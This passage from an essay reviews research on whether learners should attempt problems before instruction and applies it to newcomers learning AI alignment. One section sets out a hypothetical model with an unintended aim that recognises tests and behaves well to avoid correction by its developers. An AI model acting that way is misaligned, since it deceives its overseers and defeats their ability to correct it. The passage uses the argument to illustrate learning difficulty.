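The trend with age is encouraging for alignment, where newcomers are adults. But most of the studies used undergraduates or pupils from sixth to tenth grade. Sinha and Kapur say researchers need more studies with postgraduates and professionals before they can say much about those groups.

Problem-solving first had a moderate advantage in mathematics, basic science and medicine. Instruction first had a small advantage for skills that apply in many subjects, such as designing a fair experiment by changing only one thing at a time.

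Sinha and Kapur explain this by the feedback pupils get. A pupil who designs an experiment may try to produce an effect, as an engineer would, instead of finding out which factor causes it, and nothing in the exercise reveals the mistake. But in the striker problem, a pupil can look at the goals and see that a formula gives the wrong striker.

This result is more worrying for people who want to invent frameworks than its small size suggests, because they can easily spend months pursuing the wrong goal without any sign that something is wrong. Someone working on a well-defined question within an existing agenda is closer to the pupil with the striker problem, at least if an experiment can show when an idea has failed.

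**How closely the lesson followed the method.** Sinha and Kapur scored each problem-solving-first lesson on seven features of productive failure:

- The problem allows several solutions.
- The article contains evidence that learners produced several.
- The problem is engaging.
- Learners work in groups.
- The teacher makes it safe to try things and encourages learners to keep going.
- The later instruction builds on the learners' own solutions.
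- That instruction is a discussion rather than a lecture.

Lessons with more of these features had larger effects. According to the fitted line, going from none of the features to all of them would add about 0.65 to g. When Sinha and Kapur looked at each feature separately, the average effect for lessons with that feature ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. A newcomer who spends a weekend working alone before opening a textbook gets few of these features, so 0.58 would be an optimistic guess.

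### Is it the order, or better teaching?

The more tightly controlled studies scored lower on fidelity, which complicates the fidelity result. In 81 of the comparisons, researchers assigned learners at random and changed only the order, and these lessons averaged 32% for fidelity. In the other 85, researchers compared whole classes, and the average was 77%. The classroom studies also found a larger average advantage for problem-solving first, though the difference between the two kinds of study was not statistically significant.

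The classes in the second kind of study often differed in more than the order. They might have different teachers, or only one class might get prompts or feedback while it worked. Discussing pupils' own ideas may well improve teaching in either order, but the instruction-first class got a lesson that compared and contrasted different solutions in only about 14% of the classroom comparisons. Some of the apparent advantage of trying first could therefore come from good discussion.

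Sinha and Kapur reasonably reply that researchers who make two lessons identical except for their order may have to remove what makes each one work, and so end up comparing two poor lessons. For example, a teacher can't easily build on pupils' solutions before they have produced any. A head teacher choosing between two complete methods would want to compare each at its best, and the classroom studies are useful for that.

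A newcomer to alignment usually chooses between writing something down before reading and reading straight away. Unlike the head teacher, they can't choose a complete productive-failure course, in which an expert would take apart their framework in front of the class, because nobody offers one. The randomised studies are closer to the newcomer's choice, and they suggest a smaller benefit.

Chowrira, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *DIY productive failure*, noted that most of the evidence for the method came from lessons on statistics and other intuitive concepts, designed and taught by learning scientists. In their experiment at the University of British Columbia, the instructors of a large first-year biology course designed and taught the lessons instead. A section of 295 students that learned two topics through productive failure did better than a section of 279 that learned them through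 active learning, which was the course's normal method and is a tougher comparison than a lecture. Again, though, the experiment compared whole sections rather than students assigned at random.

### Why 0.87 is probably too high

Sinha and Kapur also give a much larger estimate of the true effect, 0.87, which they describe as accounting for publication bias. In the example of two classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be an advantage of about 13 points instead of 5, but there are good reasons not to use this estimate.

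Publication bias arises because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect. If studies that don't find one go unpublished, the average effect across published studies is too high. Sinha and Kapur first looked for signs that small studies with small effects were missing, and found none. They then used a method called a p-curve.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A p-curve includes only the significant results and shows how their p-values are distributed. If there were no real effect, a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 would be as common as one between 0 and 0.01. If there is a large effect, very small p-values are much more common. Researchers can therefore estimate the size of the effect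 from the shape of the curve, without knowing anything about the unpublished studies.

This method works well when every study measures the same effect. When the effect differs between studies, the method mostly uses studies with large effects, because those are the ones that reach significance.

Suppose researchers run 100 studies with 40 pupils in each group. In 50 of them the lesson is well designed and has a true effect of 0.8, and in the other 50 it has no effect, so the true average is 0.4. About 47 of the first 50 studies will be significant, along with perhaps one of the others in the same direction. A p-curve analysis uses only these 48 or so results and gives an estimate close to 0.8. That is about right for the well-designed lessons but twice the average for all 100 studies, even if all of them were published.

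Correcting for missing unsuccessful studies would normally lower an average. Here the correction more than doubled the average, as one would expect if the effect varies a lot. Sinha and Kapur defend the corrected estimate by arguing that the variation between studies was only moderate. But their averages range from slightly below zero for young children to 0.58 for lessons with some of the features of productive failure. The uncorrected figure of 0.36 is the better guess for the average, but it still combines the effect of the order of activities with the effect of better discussions.

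Kapur and Roll also flatter the method when they say that the effect at high fidelity, 0.58, is about three times what a good teacher achieves in a year. Studies of good teachers usually use standardised tests that cover a whole subject. In Kapur's 2012 study, pupils took a test that Kapur had written for the experiment, on a single concept, the day after the lessons. A large effect is much easier to produce on a test like that. Testing pupils the next day also doesn't show how much they would remember a year later, which matters more to someone who wants to do research.

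### What the search could have missed

Sinha and Kapur searched for papers that cited at least one of five articles on productive failure, all of which Kapur had written or co-written. They added a list of 20 articles from an earlier review and ended up with 45 articles that met their criteria. Critics trying to show that Kapur was wrong would have cited him, so the search should have found most of their papers. It was more likely to miss older experiments, or experiments by people who study worked examples and had no reason to mention productive failure. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the average.

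About three quarters of the comparisons concern mathematics and physics, and many cover a few topics such as variance. In these subjects a teacher can say what the right answer is, but nobody can yet do that for an alignment framework.

The search also stopped in June 2019, and one later result is less favourable. FORRT's *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, an entry in an open-science group's database of replications, concerns a well-known 2014 experiment by Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel. In 2024 Loibl and Timo Leuders tried the same idea on a different topic, Bayesian reasoning (revising a probability in light of new evidence). They found no overall difference between the two orders, and no benefit from building the lesson on typical student solutions.

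One failed replication on a new topic doesn't outweigh the average of 53 studies. But it comes from researchers who helped establish the method, so hostility to the method is an unlikely explanation. Ashman (2019) argues that good evidence shows learners need full guidance at some point, but that it is much less clear whether the guidance should come first. Some experiments with more complex material have favoured giving it first.

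## When does being taught first work better?

The main case for teaching first comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s. According to this theory, beginners who search for a solution on their own use up the mental capacity they need for learning. Some experiments by the theory's supporters clearly favour instruction first. But the theory doesn't reliably predict which order will work better, and recent experiments with adults have given mixed results.

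### Why searching may leave little room for learning

People can hold only three to five units of new information in working memory at once, for 10 to 20 seconds, according to Chen and Kalyuga (2019) in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first*. Long-term memory has no known limit. People who know a subject well have organised it into larger units called schemas, and a whole schema takes up little more room in working memory than a single new fact.

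A subject is therefore hard for a beginner if many of its parts make sense only together. Cognitive load theorists call this element interactivity, meaning the number of connected parts a learner has to keep in mind at once. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, give the example of animals in a forest. Learning the animals' names may take a lot of work, but a beginner can learn each name separately. To predict what happens to the hawks when there are fewer slugs, the beginner has to keep in mind both that thrushes eat slugs and that hawks eat thrushes. Someone who already knows this food chain can answer without effort, so element interactivity depends on the learner as well as the material.

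Suppose a pupil who has never solved an equation tries 5x + 6 = 11. To get x on its own, the pupil has to choose whether to remove the 5 or the 6 first. A pupil who starts by dividing by 5 may forget to divide the 6 as well, get a strange answer, and have to remember which step to return to. In 1988 Sweller argued that this kind of search, in the words of *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), "consumes working memory without building the schemas" that make up learning. The pupil may eventually find that x is 1 and still not know how to solve the next equation.

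A worked example removes the need to search for the next step. The pupil sees someone subtract 6 from both sides, which leaves 5x = 5, and then divide both sides by 5. With only one change to think about at each step, the pupil can concentrate on why it is correct.

The advantage of worked examples shrinks as pupils learn. Once they know the steps, another example adds nothing new, and they learn more by solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Supporters of cognitive load theory therefore want pupils to solve plenty of problems, but only after someone has shown them how.

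### An alignment argument with many parts

A newcomer to alignment can learn the meaning of "reward model" or "red-teaming" one term at a time. It is harder to judge whether good behaviour in tests shows that a model is safe. The argument that it may not combines several claims:

1. The model has an aim that its developers did not intend.
2. It can usually tell when someone is testing it.
3. It expects the developers to change its aim if they discover it.
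4. It cares about what happens after the tests.
5. It can work out that behaving well now will protect its aim.

If all five are true, the model will behave well in tests despite its bad aim, and passing them proves little.

Now suppose someone suggests running ten times as many tests. Whether this would help depends on how the claims fit together. More tests will probably reveal the model's aim if it can't recognise them, but may reveal nothing if it can. If the model's only goal is the task in front of it, though, it has no reason to hide anything, and even a test it recognises could be informative. Counting the suggestion itself, there are now six things to consider together, which is more than most people can manage when the ideas are unfamiliar.

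An experienced researcher knows this argument as a single idea and sees the difficulty at once. Cognitive load theory therefore suggests explaining the argument step by step before asking newcomers to find holes in it or invent a better one. But someone who has learned the five claims as a single idea may stop asking whether the fourth is true, and Benson-Tilsen worried about assumptions that people absorb in this way.

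Writing down each claim, as MIRI recommends, also reduces the load on newcomers, who no longer have to remember them all. So a week alone with a notebook is probably less overwhelming than a short exercise in class, although the notebook won't show which claims are missing.

### Ten-year-olds and light bulbs

Ashman and colleagues tested the theory's prediction at a school in Australia. In their first experiment, 64 pupils aged about 10 had to find the most energy-saving light bulb from a table like this one. The pupils' version left out the last column, which shows the answer.

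| Bulb | Electrical energy used per second | Light energy given out per second | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 joules | 15 joules | 50% |
| B | 20 joules | 12 joules | 60% |
| C | 30 joules | 12 joules | 40% |

Many pupils pick A, the bulb that gives out the most light. The right method is to divide each bulb's light by its electrical energy and compare the results. Ashman and colleagues counted eight interacting elements in this task.

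The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to spend 15 minutes on a booklet of problems either before or after they all attended the same 25-minute lesson. While one group solved problems, the other read about topics such as deep-sea organisms, so both groups spent the same amount of time on each activity.

Six days later, the pupils who had the lesson first scored an average of 24.7 out of 35 on similar problems, against 17.6 for those who had tried first (effect size 0.56). On transfer problems, such as comparing electric fans, the averages were 11.4 and 8.3 out of 28. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the order may still have affected transfer.

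The second experiment, with 71 other pupils, added a step. The table now gave the heat from each bulb instead of the light, so pupils first had to subtract the heat from the electrical energy. A bulb that uses 150 joules and gives out 96 as heat produces 54 joules of light, so it is 36% efficient. A bulb that uses 100 joules and gives out 70 as heat is only 30% efficient, even though it produces less heat. Ashman and colleagues counted 12 elements this time. The next day, the pupils taught first did better on similar problems (31.1 against 21.4 out of 48) and on transfer problems (15.2 against 10.2 out of 27), and both differences were significant.

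This is good evidence that instruction first worked better for this lesson, but much weaker evidence that element interactivity was the reason. When the number of elements increased from 8 to 12, the effect size rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 on similar problems and from 0.47 to 0.56 on transfer problems. Ashman and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test an easy version of the lesson, where the theory would predict that the advantage disappears or reverses.

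The pupils' age could explain part of the result, since Sinha and Kapur's average for children of this age also slightly favoured instruction first. A difference in practice could also explain part of it. The pupils who tried first never worked through the booklet once they knew the method, because they were reading about sea creatures by then, and most of the marks in the test were for correct calculations. A researcher who thinks first and reads afterwards can still practise the established methods after learning them.

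### Methods and concepts

Chen and Kalyuga reviewed 23 studies that compared the two orders, with more than 3,000 participants. Instruction first worked better in ten studies, with an average effect of 0.63, and problem-solving first worked better in 15, with an average effect of 0.96. Two studies are in both counts because their experiments gave opposite results.

Chen and Kalyuga call both advantages robust, but their averages can't show this, because they calculated the average advantage of each order using only the studies in which that order won. Even if the order made no difference, each order would win in some studies by chance, and both averages would still look like real advantages.

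Splitting the studies by type of knowledge is more useful. Of the 17 studies of conceptual knowledge, 15 favoured problem-solving first. For procedural knowledge, all but one favoured instruction first. Sinha and Kapur's average effect for procedural knowledge was close to zero, so the two reviews differ on whether trying first harms procedural learning, though neither suggests that it helps.

For a newcomer to alignment, this supports Turner's exception for basic tools. Someone who needs to fine-tune a model or use a standard proof technique should probably begin with a worked example. The case for trying first is stronger when the aim is to understand why a definition takes the form it does.

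Chen and Kalyuga also estimated the element interactivity of the materials in each study. They counted at least 20 elements in the football strikers problem, one for each season, compared with 12 in the harder of the two light-bulb tasks. In studies that used the strikers problem or similar ones, pupils who tried first usually understood the concept better, although according to the theory, the greater overload should have given instruction first a clear advantage.

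Chen and Kalyuga admit that this partly contradicts the theory and suggest two explanations. Pupils may become familiar with some of the parts separately during a failed attempt, so they have less to take in when the teacher puts everything together. Or the attempt may have a different purpose from the lesson, such as reminding pupils of what they know or getting them interested. Both explanations are plausible, but a teacher can't use either to decide in advance which order to choose.

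Cognitive load theorists have also counted elements inconsistently. Ashman and colleagues suggested that pupils who try first do better on concepts because conceptual questions probably involve fewer interacting elements. They cited Kapur's 2014 experiments and a study of what children think the equals sign means. A few months later, Chen and Kalyuga rated the materials in both studies as high in element interactivity. Kalyuga co-wrote both articles. The theory is hard to test if its supporters can explain a result by a low count and then describe the same materials as having a high one. Anyone who counts the claims in an alignment argument should therefore treat the total as a rough guide.

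The theory's predictions have been more accurate when tasks clearly differ in complexity. In experiments by Ouhao Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller, secondary school pupils remembered geometric formulas better if they had produced the formulas themselves instead of reading them. But when pupils had to use the formulas to solve problems, those who had studied worked examples did better.

### What adults with more or less knowledge gain

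Most of these studies involved beginners. Only two of the 23 in Chen and Kalyuga's review had learners with substantial prior knowledge, and both favoured problem-solving first. That fits the expertise reversal effect, but two studies are very little evidence.

He, Fiorella and Lemons (2025), in *Does Instruction-First or Problem-Solving-First Depend on Learners' Prior Knowledge?*, gave the same lesson to American undergraduates in an introductory biology course and a more advanced biochemistry course. The lesson covered noncovalent interactions, which are attractions between molecules, or parts of a molecule, that don't involve sharing electrons. Within each course, the researchers randomly assigned students to start with either instruction or problem solving.

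The students spent 25 minutes in class on a problem in which they had to predict how two mutations would change one of a protein's interactions, and explain why. Before or after class, they watched 26 minutes of video at home, which worked through the correct reasoning and compared it with common student ideas. Later, everyone took a test with three problems like the one in class and three less similar ones about how a drug binds to a protein.

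| | Introductory biology (367 students) | Biochemistry (138 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge, median out of 22 | 12 | 16 |
| Similar problems, tried first (average out of 24) | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Similar problems, taught first | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Less similar problems, tried first | 8.0 | 11.3 |
| Less similar problems, taught first | 6.4 | 12.7 |

On similar problems, the biology students did better if they had tried first, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the biochemistry students did better if they had watched the video first, by about a quarter. Cognitive load theory would predict the opposite, with the least knowledgeable students gaining most from instruction first. Productive failure doesn't explain the results either, because its supporters expect trying first to help both groups.

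He and colleagues report no significant difference on the less similar problems in either course. For the biochemistry students, though, the paper prints p = 0.44 next to an F value of 4.14, which corresponds to a p of about 0.044. If the F value is right, being taught first also gave these students a significant advantage on these problems.

He and colleagues suggest that the biochemistry students recognised the topic and assumed they could already solve the problem, so they relied on rules of thumb and didn't notice what they were missing. The short quizzes in the video give this some support. Students who tried the problem first scored lower on them than those who didn't in biochemistry, but higher in introductory biology. However, the two courses differed in more than students' knowledge. Within each course, a student's prior knowledge didn't significantly change which order worked better,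 although the scores may have varied too little to reveal an effect.

If the explanation is right, it matters for alignment because many newcomers have already read blog posts or listened to podcasts about the field. They may be more like the biochemistry students than the biologists, and write down a familiar argument without noticing its gaps. Their own attempt at a framework would probably help them more if someone questioned it before they read further.

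### Weaker evidence for trying first

Three other recent studies seem to support problem-solving first, but all have serious limitations.

Baumgartner, Daguati and colleagues (2025), in *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics*, added ten voluntary exercise sheets to a one-year course for engineering students in Zurich. Students tried each sheet before the lecture on its topic, and the lecturer began by discussing the sheet. Over four years, average final exam results were 0.28 to 0.59 standard deviations higher than in earlier years.

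The study had no control group, and the students still did their usual homework after the lectures, so the new sheets gave them extra work as well as a different order. Students who did more of the sheets got better marks, but hard-working students would probably do both. Baumgartner and colleagues decline to say which part of the design caused the improvement. At most, the study shows that students in a large university course on abstract mathematics can attempt problems before lectures without obvious harm.

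In *How Instructional Sequence and Personalized Support Impact Diagnostic Strategy Learning*, Güreş, Nazaretsky and colleagues (2025) studied how people learn to investigate a problem with several possible causes, which is closer to research. In a computer simulation, 80 Swiss pharmacy apprentices advised a father whose baby had diarrhoea. They had to ask about symptoms, consider other people such as the mother, and judge how likely each cause was. The researchers taught them a strategy for this either before or after the conversation, then gave them new cases.

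The main analysis found no effect of the order, although according to the article's summary, trying first led to significantly better performance on transfer. Only one of ten comparisons between the groups was significant: in the second case, which was similar to the first, apprentices who had tried first asked 64% of the relevant questions about other people, against 49% for those taught first (p = 0.044). If the order made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 40%. The groups also received different examples, because only those who had tried first could learn from their own conversation. This study therefore gives hardly any reason to prefer either order.

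*Investigating the Use of Productive Failure as a Design Paradigm* (Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara, 2024) describes a Python programming experiment in which nine students had a 15-minute lesson before a task and seven had it afterwards. The seven who had tried first did better on another task two weeks later. Heart-rate sensors suggested that they were under more mental strain during their first attempt, as cognitive load theory would predict, but the strain doesn't seem to have stopped them from learning. With only seven students in that group, though, one or two good programmers could have produced the result.

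### Practice without an explanation

It is easier to show that learners need an explanation at some point than that it should come first. Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, taught adults an invented category of shapes defined by three features. Participants learned the category quickly from a rule with well-chosen examples, whether this came before or after practice. They never learned it within a session from practice alone, which consisted of guessing and finding out whether they were right.

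The study tested the two orders in separate experiments, the first with only four participants, so it can't show that the order is unimportant. But its results fit Wentworth's account of 3-SAT, in which a month of attempts became useful once he studied the theory.

Beginners may also need some knowledge before they can learn from mistakes in other people's work. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) describes a computer tutor for logic that gave some students faulty solutions to correct. Those with little prior knowledge learned no more than a comparison group. If the same is true in alignment, beginners may get little from breaking other people's proposals, which Benson-Tilsen recommends, until they have seen someone do it well.

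Newcomers can also now get an explanation from an AI model before they have attempted a problem themselves. *Ascertaining Learning* warns mathematics students that this removes the struggle that makes productive failure work. Newcomers who want to think first therefore have to choose not to ask the model until they have made an attempt.

### What would count as a fair test?

Sweller and his critics also disagree about what kind of experiment could settle the matter. Much of their argument is about inquiry learning, in which pupils investigate a question with some guidance. Inquiry learning is broader than productive failure, but it raises the same problems of evidence.

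Critics of problem-solving first say that too many studies change several things at once. In *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper "Let's talk evidence"*, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a new programme may bring better-organised material, new technology, or teachers with recent extra training. Pupils may also work harder because they know they are part of something new. If results improve, nobody can tell which of these was responsible. Ashman and colleagues found the same fault in some of the best-known studies of trying first. In one, different teachers taught the two groups, and in another, the groups did different tasks.

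Ashman and colleagues list 11 studies in favour of trying first, and accept that five of them changed only the order of trying and being taught. Bad experiments could therefore explain some of the advantage, but not all of it.

The critics prefer a test in which one group studies a worked example and then solves a problem, while the other group solves the problem first and then studies the example. According to Ashman and colleagues, the group that saw the example first did better in every such comparison.

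Defenders of productive failure can reply that this isn't an example of it, because no teacher compares the learners' attempts with the right answer. According to He and colleagues, Kapur has also complained that much of the evidence for explicit instruction comes from comparisons with learners who solved problems without guidance or feedback. Those comparisons show that people need teaching, which Kapur doesn't dispute.

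Strict experimental control can also spoil teaching first. In Kapur's 2014 study, pupils who were taught first then had to spend a long time solving one problem in several ways, so that their task would match the other group's. Ashman and colleagues reasonably object that hardly any teacher would ask this of pupils who already know the right method.

de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2023), in *Let's talk evidence*, argue that any realistic lesson combines several elements, whichever approach it follows. They also deny that ordinary teaching is an unfairly weak opponent for a new programme, because teachers have years of experience with it and pupils know what to expect. Sweller and colleagues answer that familiarity might just as well make people complacent. But they concede that randomised experiments tend to be short and can be difficult to run in normal classrooms.

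The most convincing way to compare direct instruction with inquiry is to design both carefully and assign pupils to them at random. De Jong and colleagues describe such an experiment by David Schuster and others, who taught physics for eight days on summer courses to more than 100 pupils a year for five years. Schuster's team found no significant difference between the two methods. If the choice of method had a very large effect on learning, a study like this should have found it.

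Sweller and colleagues also object, more basically, that students shouldn't have to imitate scientists. People can learn by trying out possibilities or by asking someone who knows, and asking is much faster. Scientists try out possibilities because nobody can tell them the answer, but students have a teacher who can.

The argument for teaching first is strong for the standard deviation. In alignment, it applies to the reasons earlier proposals failed, because other researchers can explain them. It doesn't apply to choosing a framework, so some newcomers will have to search for one, even if that is inefficient.

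## Which part of the exercise produces the benefit?

In a productive-failure lesson, pupils recall what they know, produce several solutions, notice that something is wrong with them, and then hear a teacher compare them with the accepted one. Experiments that change one activity at a time give the strongest support for the final comparison as the source of the benefit. Trying first seems to make that comparison more useful, but pupils who try first and then get an ordinary lesson don't seem to understand much more than pupils who get the lesson first.

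### Three explanations

In 2017 Katharina Loibl, Ido Roll and Nikol Rummel reviewed the research on problem-solving before instruction and proposed three mechanisms, which Loibl and colleagues summarise in their 2020 article. Attempting a problem makes learners recall relevant knowledge, so they have something to connect the lesson to. It also shows them that they have gaps in their knowledge. And it can lead them to the problem's deep features, which any correct solution has to take into account, such as how many seasons each striker has played.

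Pupils seem to notice that their solutions are faulty. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2021), 24 pupils thought aloud while working on the striker problem, and about 92% pointed out limitations of their own ideas. But Loibl and Rummel (2014) distinguish between sensing that something is missing and knowing which part is missing. A pupil may see that a formula picks the wrong striker without realising that it needs a fixed point to measure from. Loibl and Rummel suggest that learners find the specific gap by comparing their solution with the accepted one.

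Learners can get some of this benefit without a long attempt. Sinha and Kapur (2019), in *When Productive Failure Fails*, suggest that a short test on a similar topic can shrink the advantage of trying first, because the test already makes everyone recall what they know and notice some gaps.

Researchers still haven't agreed on how the mechanisms work, according to the University of Education Freiburg, which coordinated a research network on the subject from 2020 to 2024. The network's members, who included Kapur, Loibl and Roll, now want to study "intermediate knowledge", which is what learners know between the first activity and the second. An experiment that tests people only at the end can't measure this directly.

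### What the teacher does with the attempts

In many of the studies that favoured productive failure, only the pupils who tried the problems before being taught heard a teacher discuss faulty solutions. An experiment has to vary both the order and the discussion to separate their effects. Loibl, Rummel and Holzäpfel describe such an experiment with 240 tenth-graders in *Aufgreifen von Schülerlösungen in nachfolgenden Instruktionsphasen ist wichtig für den Lernerfolg*.

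Some pupils spent a school lesson on a problem about variance before a teacher explained the concept, and the others had the explanation first and then practised. Within each order, some teachers explained the accepted method with a model solution. Others developed the formula from typical pupils' solutions and discussed the strengths and weaknesses of each. These were the average scores for conceptual knowledge:

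| | Model solution only | Typical pupils' solutions discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Tried first | 1.29 | 2.63 |
| Taught first | 1.17 | 1.68 |

Trying first added nearly a point when pupils then had the discussion, but made almost no difference when they had the ordinary explanation. The discussion also helped pupils who had not tried first, but by only about half a point. Procedural scores differed little among the four groups.

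Loibl and Rummel found the same pattern in an experiment published in 2014. Loibl and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.9 for the type of lesson and 0.6 for the order.

As in Kapur and Bielaczyc's comparison, the test probably favours pupils who have discussed faulty solutions. Hartmann and colleagues later reused Loibl and Rummel's test, and their version gave three of the seven points for conceptual knowledge to finding and explaining errors in typical pupils' solutions. But this advantage can't easily explain the difference between 2.63 and 1.68, because both of those groups had heard the discussion. A more serious reason for doubt is that Loibl and Leuders didn't find the same pattern when they taught Bayesian reasoning.

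A 2020 experiment by Loibl and colleagues supports the other part of the result, that the order alone does little. They randomly assigned 181 Dutch pupils individually to try first or to watch a video first. Everyone saw the same nine-minute video, which contained no faulty solutions. Pupils who tried first averaged 1.4 out of 8 for conceptual understanding, and those who saw the video first averaged 1.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The pupils who saw the video first did significantly better on calculations.

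Loibl and colleagues also tried contrasting cases, which are small sets of data that differ in one feature at a time. If two strikers have the same range but one is obviously steadier, a pupil can see that the range is not enough to measure consistency. The cases made no significant difference, but pupils spent only 15 minutes on the problem, nobody told them how to use the cases, and all four groups scored badly. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught adolescents physics concepts such as density. Those who used contrasting cases to invent a formula were more likely to grasp the underlying structure than those who learned the formula first and then practised on the same cases.

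A count of earlier results also suggests that the benefit comes from the discussion. Sinha and Kapur sorted 60 comparisons of trying first with instruction first by outcome. The teacher built on learners' solutions in 23 of the 36 comparisons where trying first did better, 6 of the 17 with no significant difference, and none of the 7 where it did worse. None of those 7 used group work either, so the count can't separate the effects of the two practices. In the other 13 of the 36 comparisons where trying first did better, the teacher didn't build on learners' solutions, so a lesson can succeed without this.

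Newcomers to alignment who try a problem and then read have to compare their attempts with the reading themselves, and many probably won't without a prompt. Loibl and Leuders found in 2019 that students don't spontaneously compare correct and incorrect solutions. Kosoy's advice to ask what other researchers understood that you didn't is therefore an important part of the exercise. The teachers in the German experiment discussed typical solutions rather than each pupil's own, so a text that explains what is wrong with common first ideas about alignment might partly replace a teacher, even though its author has never seen the reader's attempt.

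### Watching someone else fail

Kapur's 2014 study suggested that making your own mistakes is better than studying other people's. Hartmann and colleagues suspected this was because Kapur's pupils had seen only the finished solutions, without the thinking behind them.

In one experiment, German pupils aged about 16 were randomly assigned to one of three activities, and results from 173 of them were analysed. One group tried the striker problem for 45 minutes. Another watched a recording of a student thinking aloud while producing six faulty solutions. The third saw only the six solutions. Everyone then had the same lesson, in which the experimenter compared typical faulty solutions with the accepted one.

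The pupils who had watched the whole process scored highest on conceptual knowledge, averaging 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for those who had seen only the solutions and 2.2 for those who had tried the problem themselves. The advantage of watching over trying was statistically significant only among pupils who already knew a fair amount of the relevant mathematics. *Productive versus vicarious failure*, by Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, reports another experiment, in which watching and trying were equally effective.

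The recorded student's attempts may have been more instructive than most pupils' own would have been. Hartmann and colleagues chose her partly because she had clear handwriting and produced six solutions, the best of which contained two of the four parts of the correct formula. Someone stuck on their first idea for 45 minutes sees much less of the problem.

The experiment also raised doubts about the role of knowledge gaps. Hartmann and colleagues expected pupils who felt that their knowledge was incomplete to learn more from the lesson, but their data did not support this. This may be because pupils are bad at reporting what they don't know.

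Studying a correct solution can also prepare people for a lesson. Hartmann and colleagues cite experiments by Inga Glogger-Frey and others in which some students studied and explained a worked solution before the lesson, while others tried to invent one. The students with the worked solution did better on a later transfer test, but another team found no difference.

*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis from ETH Zurich, averages 118 comparisons from 33 articles. Each comparison set unaided attempts before a lesson against either attempts with some help or other ways of making sense of the material, such as reading worked examples, writing explanations or making up problems. Unaided attempts had an average advantage of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the true advantage could be moderate, or there could be none.

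These experiments measured only understanding, but they suggest that people don't necessarily have to invent something themselves to understand it better. For a newcomer to alignment, watching an experienced researcher work through a proposal that fails might be as useful as spending a weekend working on the problem alone. But it would also introduce the newcomer to that researcher's assumptions, which Turner wanted to avoid.

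### Help during the attempt

The ETH meta-analysis suggests that teachers who want pupils to struggle can give hints without spoiling the exercise. It compared unaided attempts with scaffolded ones, in which learners get hints, prompts or other support while they work. The difference after the lesson was −0.08, very slightly in favour of help, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04.

This is stronger evidence than a null result usually provides, because a separate Bayesian analysis gave a 99% probability that the true difference is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, or three points on an exam where the standard deviation is 15. So on average, scaffolding makes hardly any difference in either direction.

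*From problem-solving to sensemaking* also gives estimates corrected for publication bias, which are 0.55 against scaffolding and 0.64 against the other activities. The first correction turns a tiny disadvantage for unaided attempts into a moderate advantage. That is hard to believe, as is the corrected figure of 0.87 in Sinha and Kapur's later meta-analysis.

Some hints may still be useful despite the average. According to *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, most of the support in existing studies was meant to lead learners towards the right answer. Support with a different aim may work better. Sinha and Kapur mention a study by Julian Roelle and Kirsten Berthold in which learners who got help finding the important similarities and differences between cases understood the concept better after the lesson. Westermann and Rummel (2012), who delayed instruction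 for university mathematics students relearning a topic, concluded that the main issue may be when to give which kind of support.

A newcomer who gets stuck on a first attempt can therefore probably accept a hint without losing the gain in understanding. The hint could still make their ideas less original.

### Making up the question

Inventing a framework includes deciding what to ask, which the striker problem doesn't require. *The preparatory effects of problem solving versus problem posing* (Kapur, 2015) reports two randomised studies in which some students tried to solve a new problem before a mathematics lesson, while others made up their own problems.

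In the first study, the students who made up problems also solved them where they could. After the lesson, they did significantly better on transfer than the students who had worked on the given problem, and about equally well on procedures and concepts. In the second study, the students who made up problems did not try to solve them. They understood the concept less well than those who had worked on the given problem but still did better on transfer, though by a smaller margin.

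Kapur (2017), in *Examining the preparatory effects of problem generation and solution generation*, then tested the difference between the two kinds of posing directly. He gave 72 ninth-graders in India this table of goals:

| Game | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike | 14 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| Dave | 13 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 14 |

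All the pupils had an hour to think of as many mathematical questions about the table as they could. Kapur randomly assigned half of them to answer their questions where possible and told the other half not to. Then both groups went to the same lecture on the standard deviation. Those who had answered their questions understood the concept significantly better, but the groups did not differ significantly in procedural knowledge or transfer.

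Answering the questions might matter. A pupil could ask which man scored more goals, add them up, and find that both scored 154. Another could ask who won more of the head-to-head comparisons and find that Mike did, by five games to three. Neither question has much to do with the standard deviation, but the tie might make the first pupil look for another way to tell the players apart. Dave is slightly steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.6 against Mike's 1.8. A pupil who only writes down the question about totals never finds out that the totals don't separate the players.

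Kapur suggests that making up several questions about the same data helps transfer because pupils learn to see the data in more than one way. This is plausible, but so far only a few studies by one researcher support it. Those studies tested transfer to problems an examiner had written, so they don't show that people who pose problems in class become better at finding new research questions.

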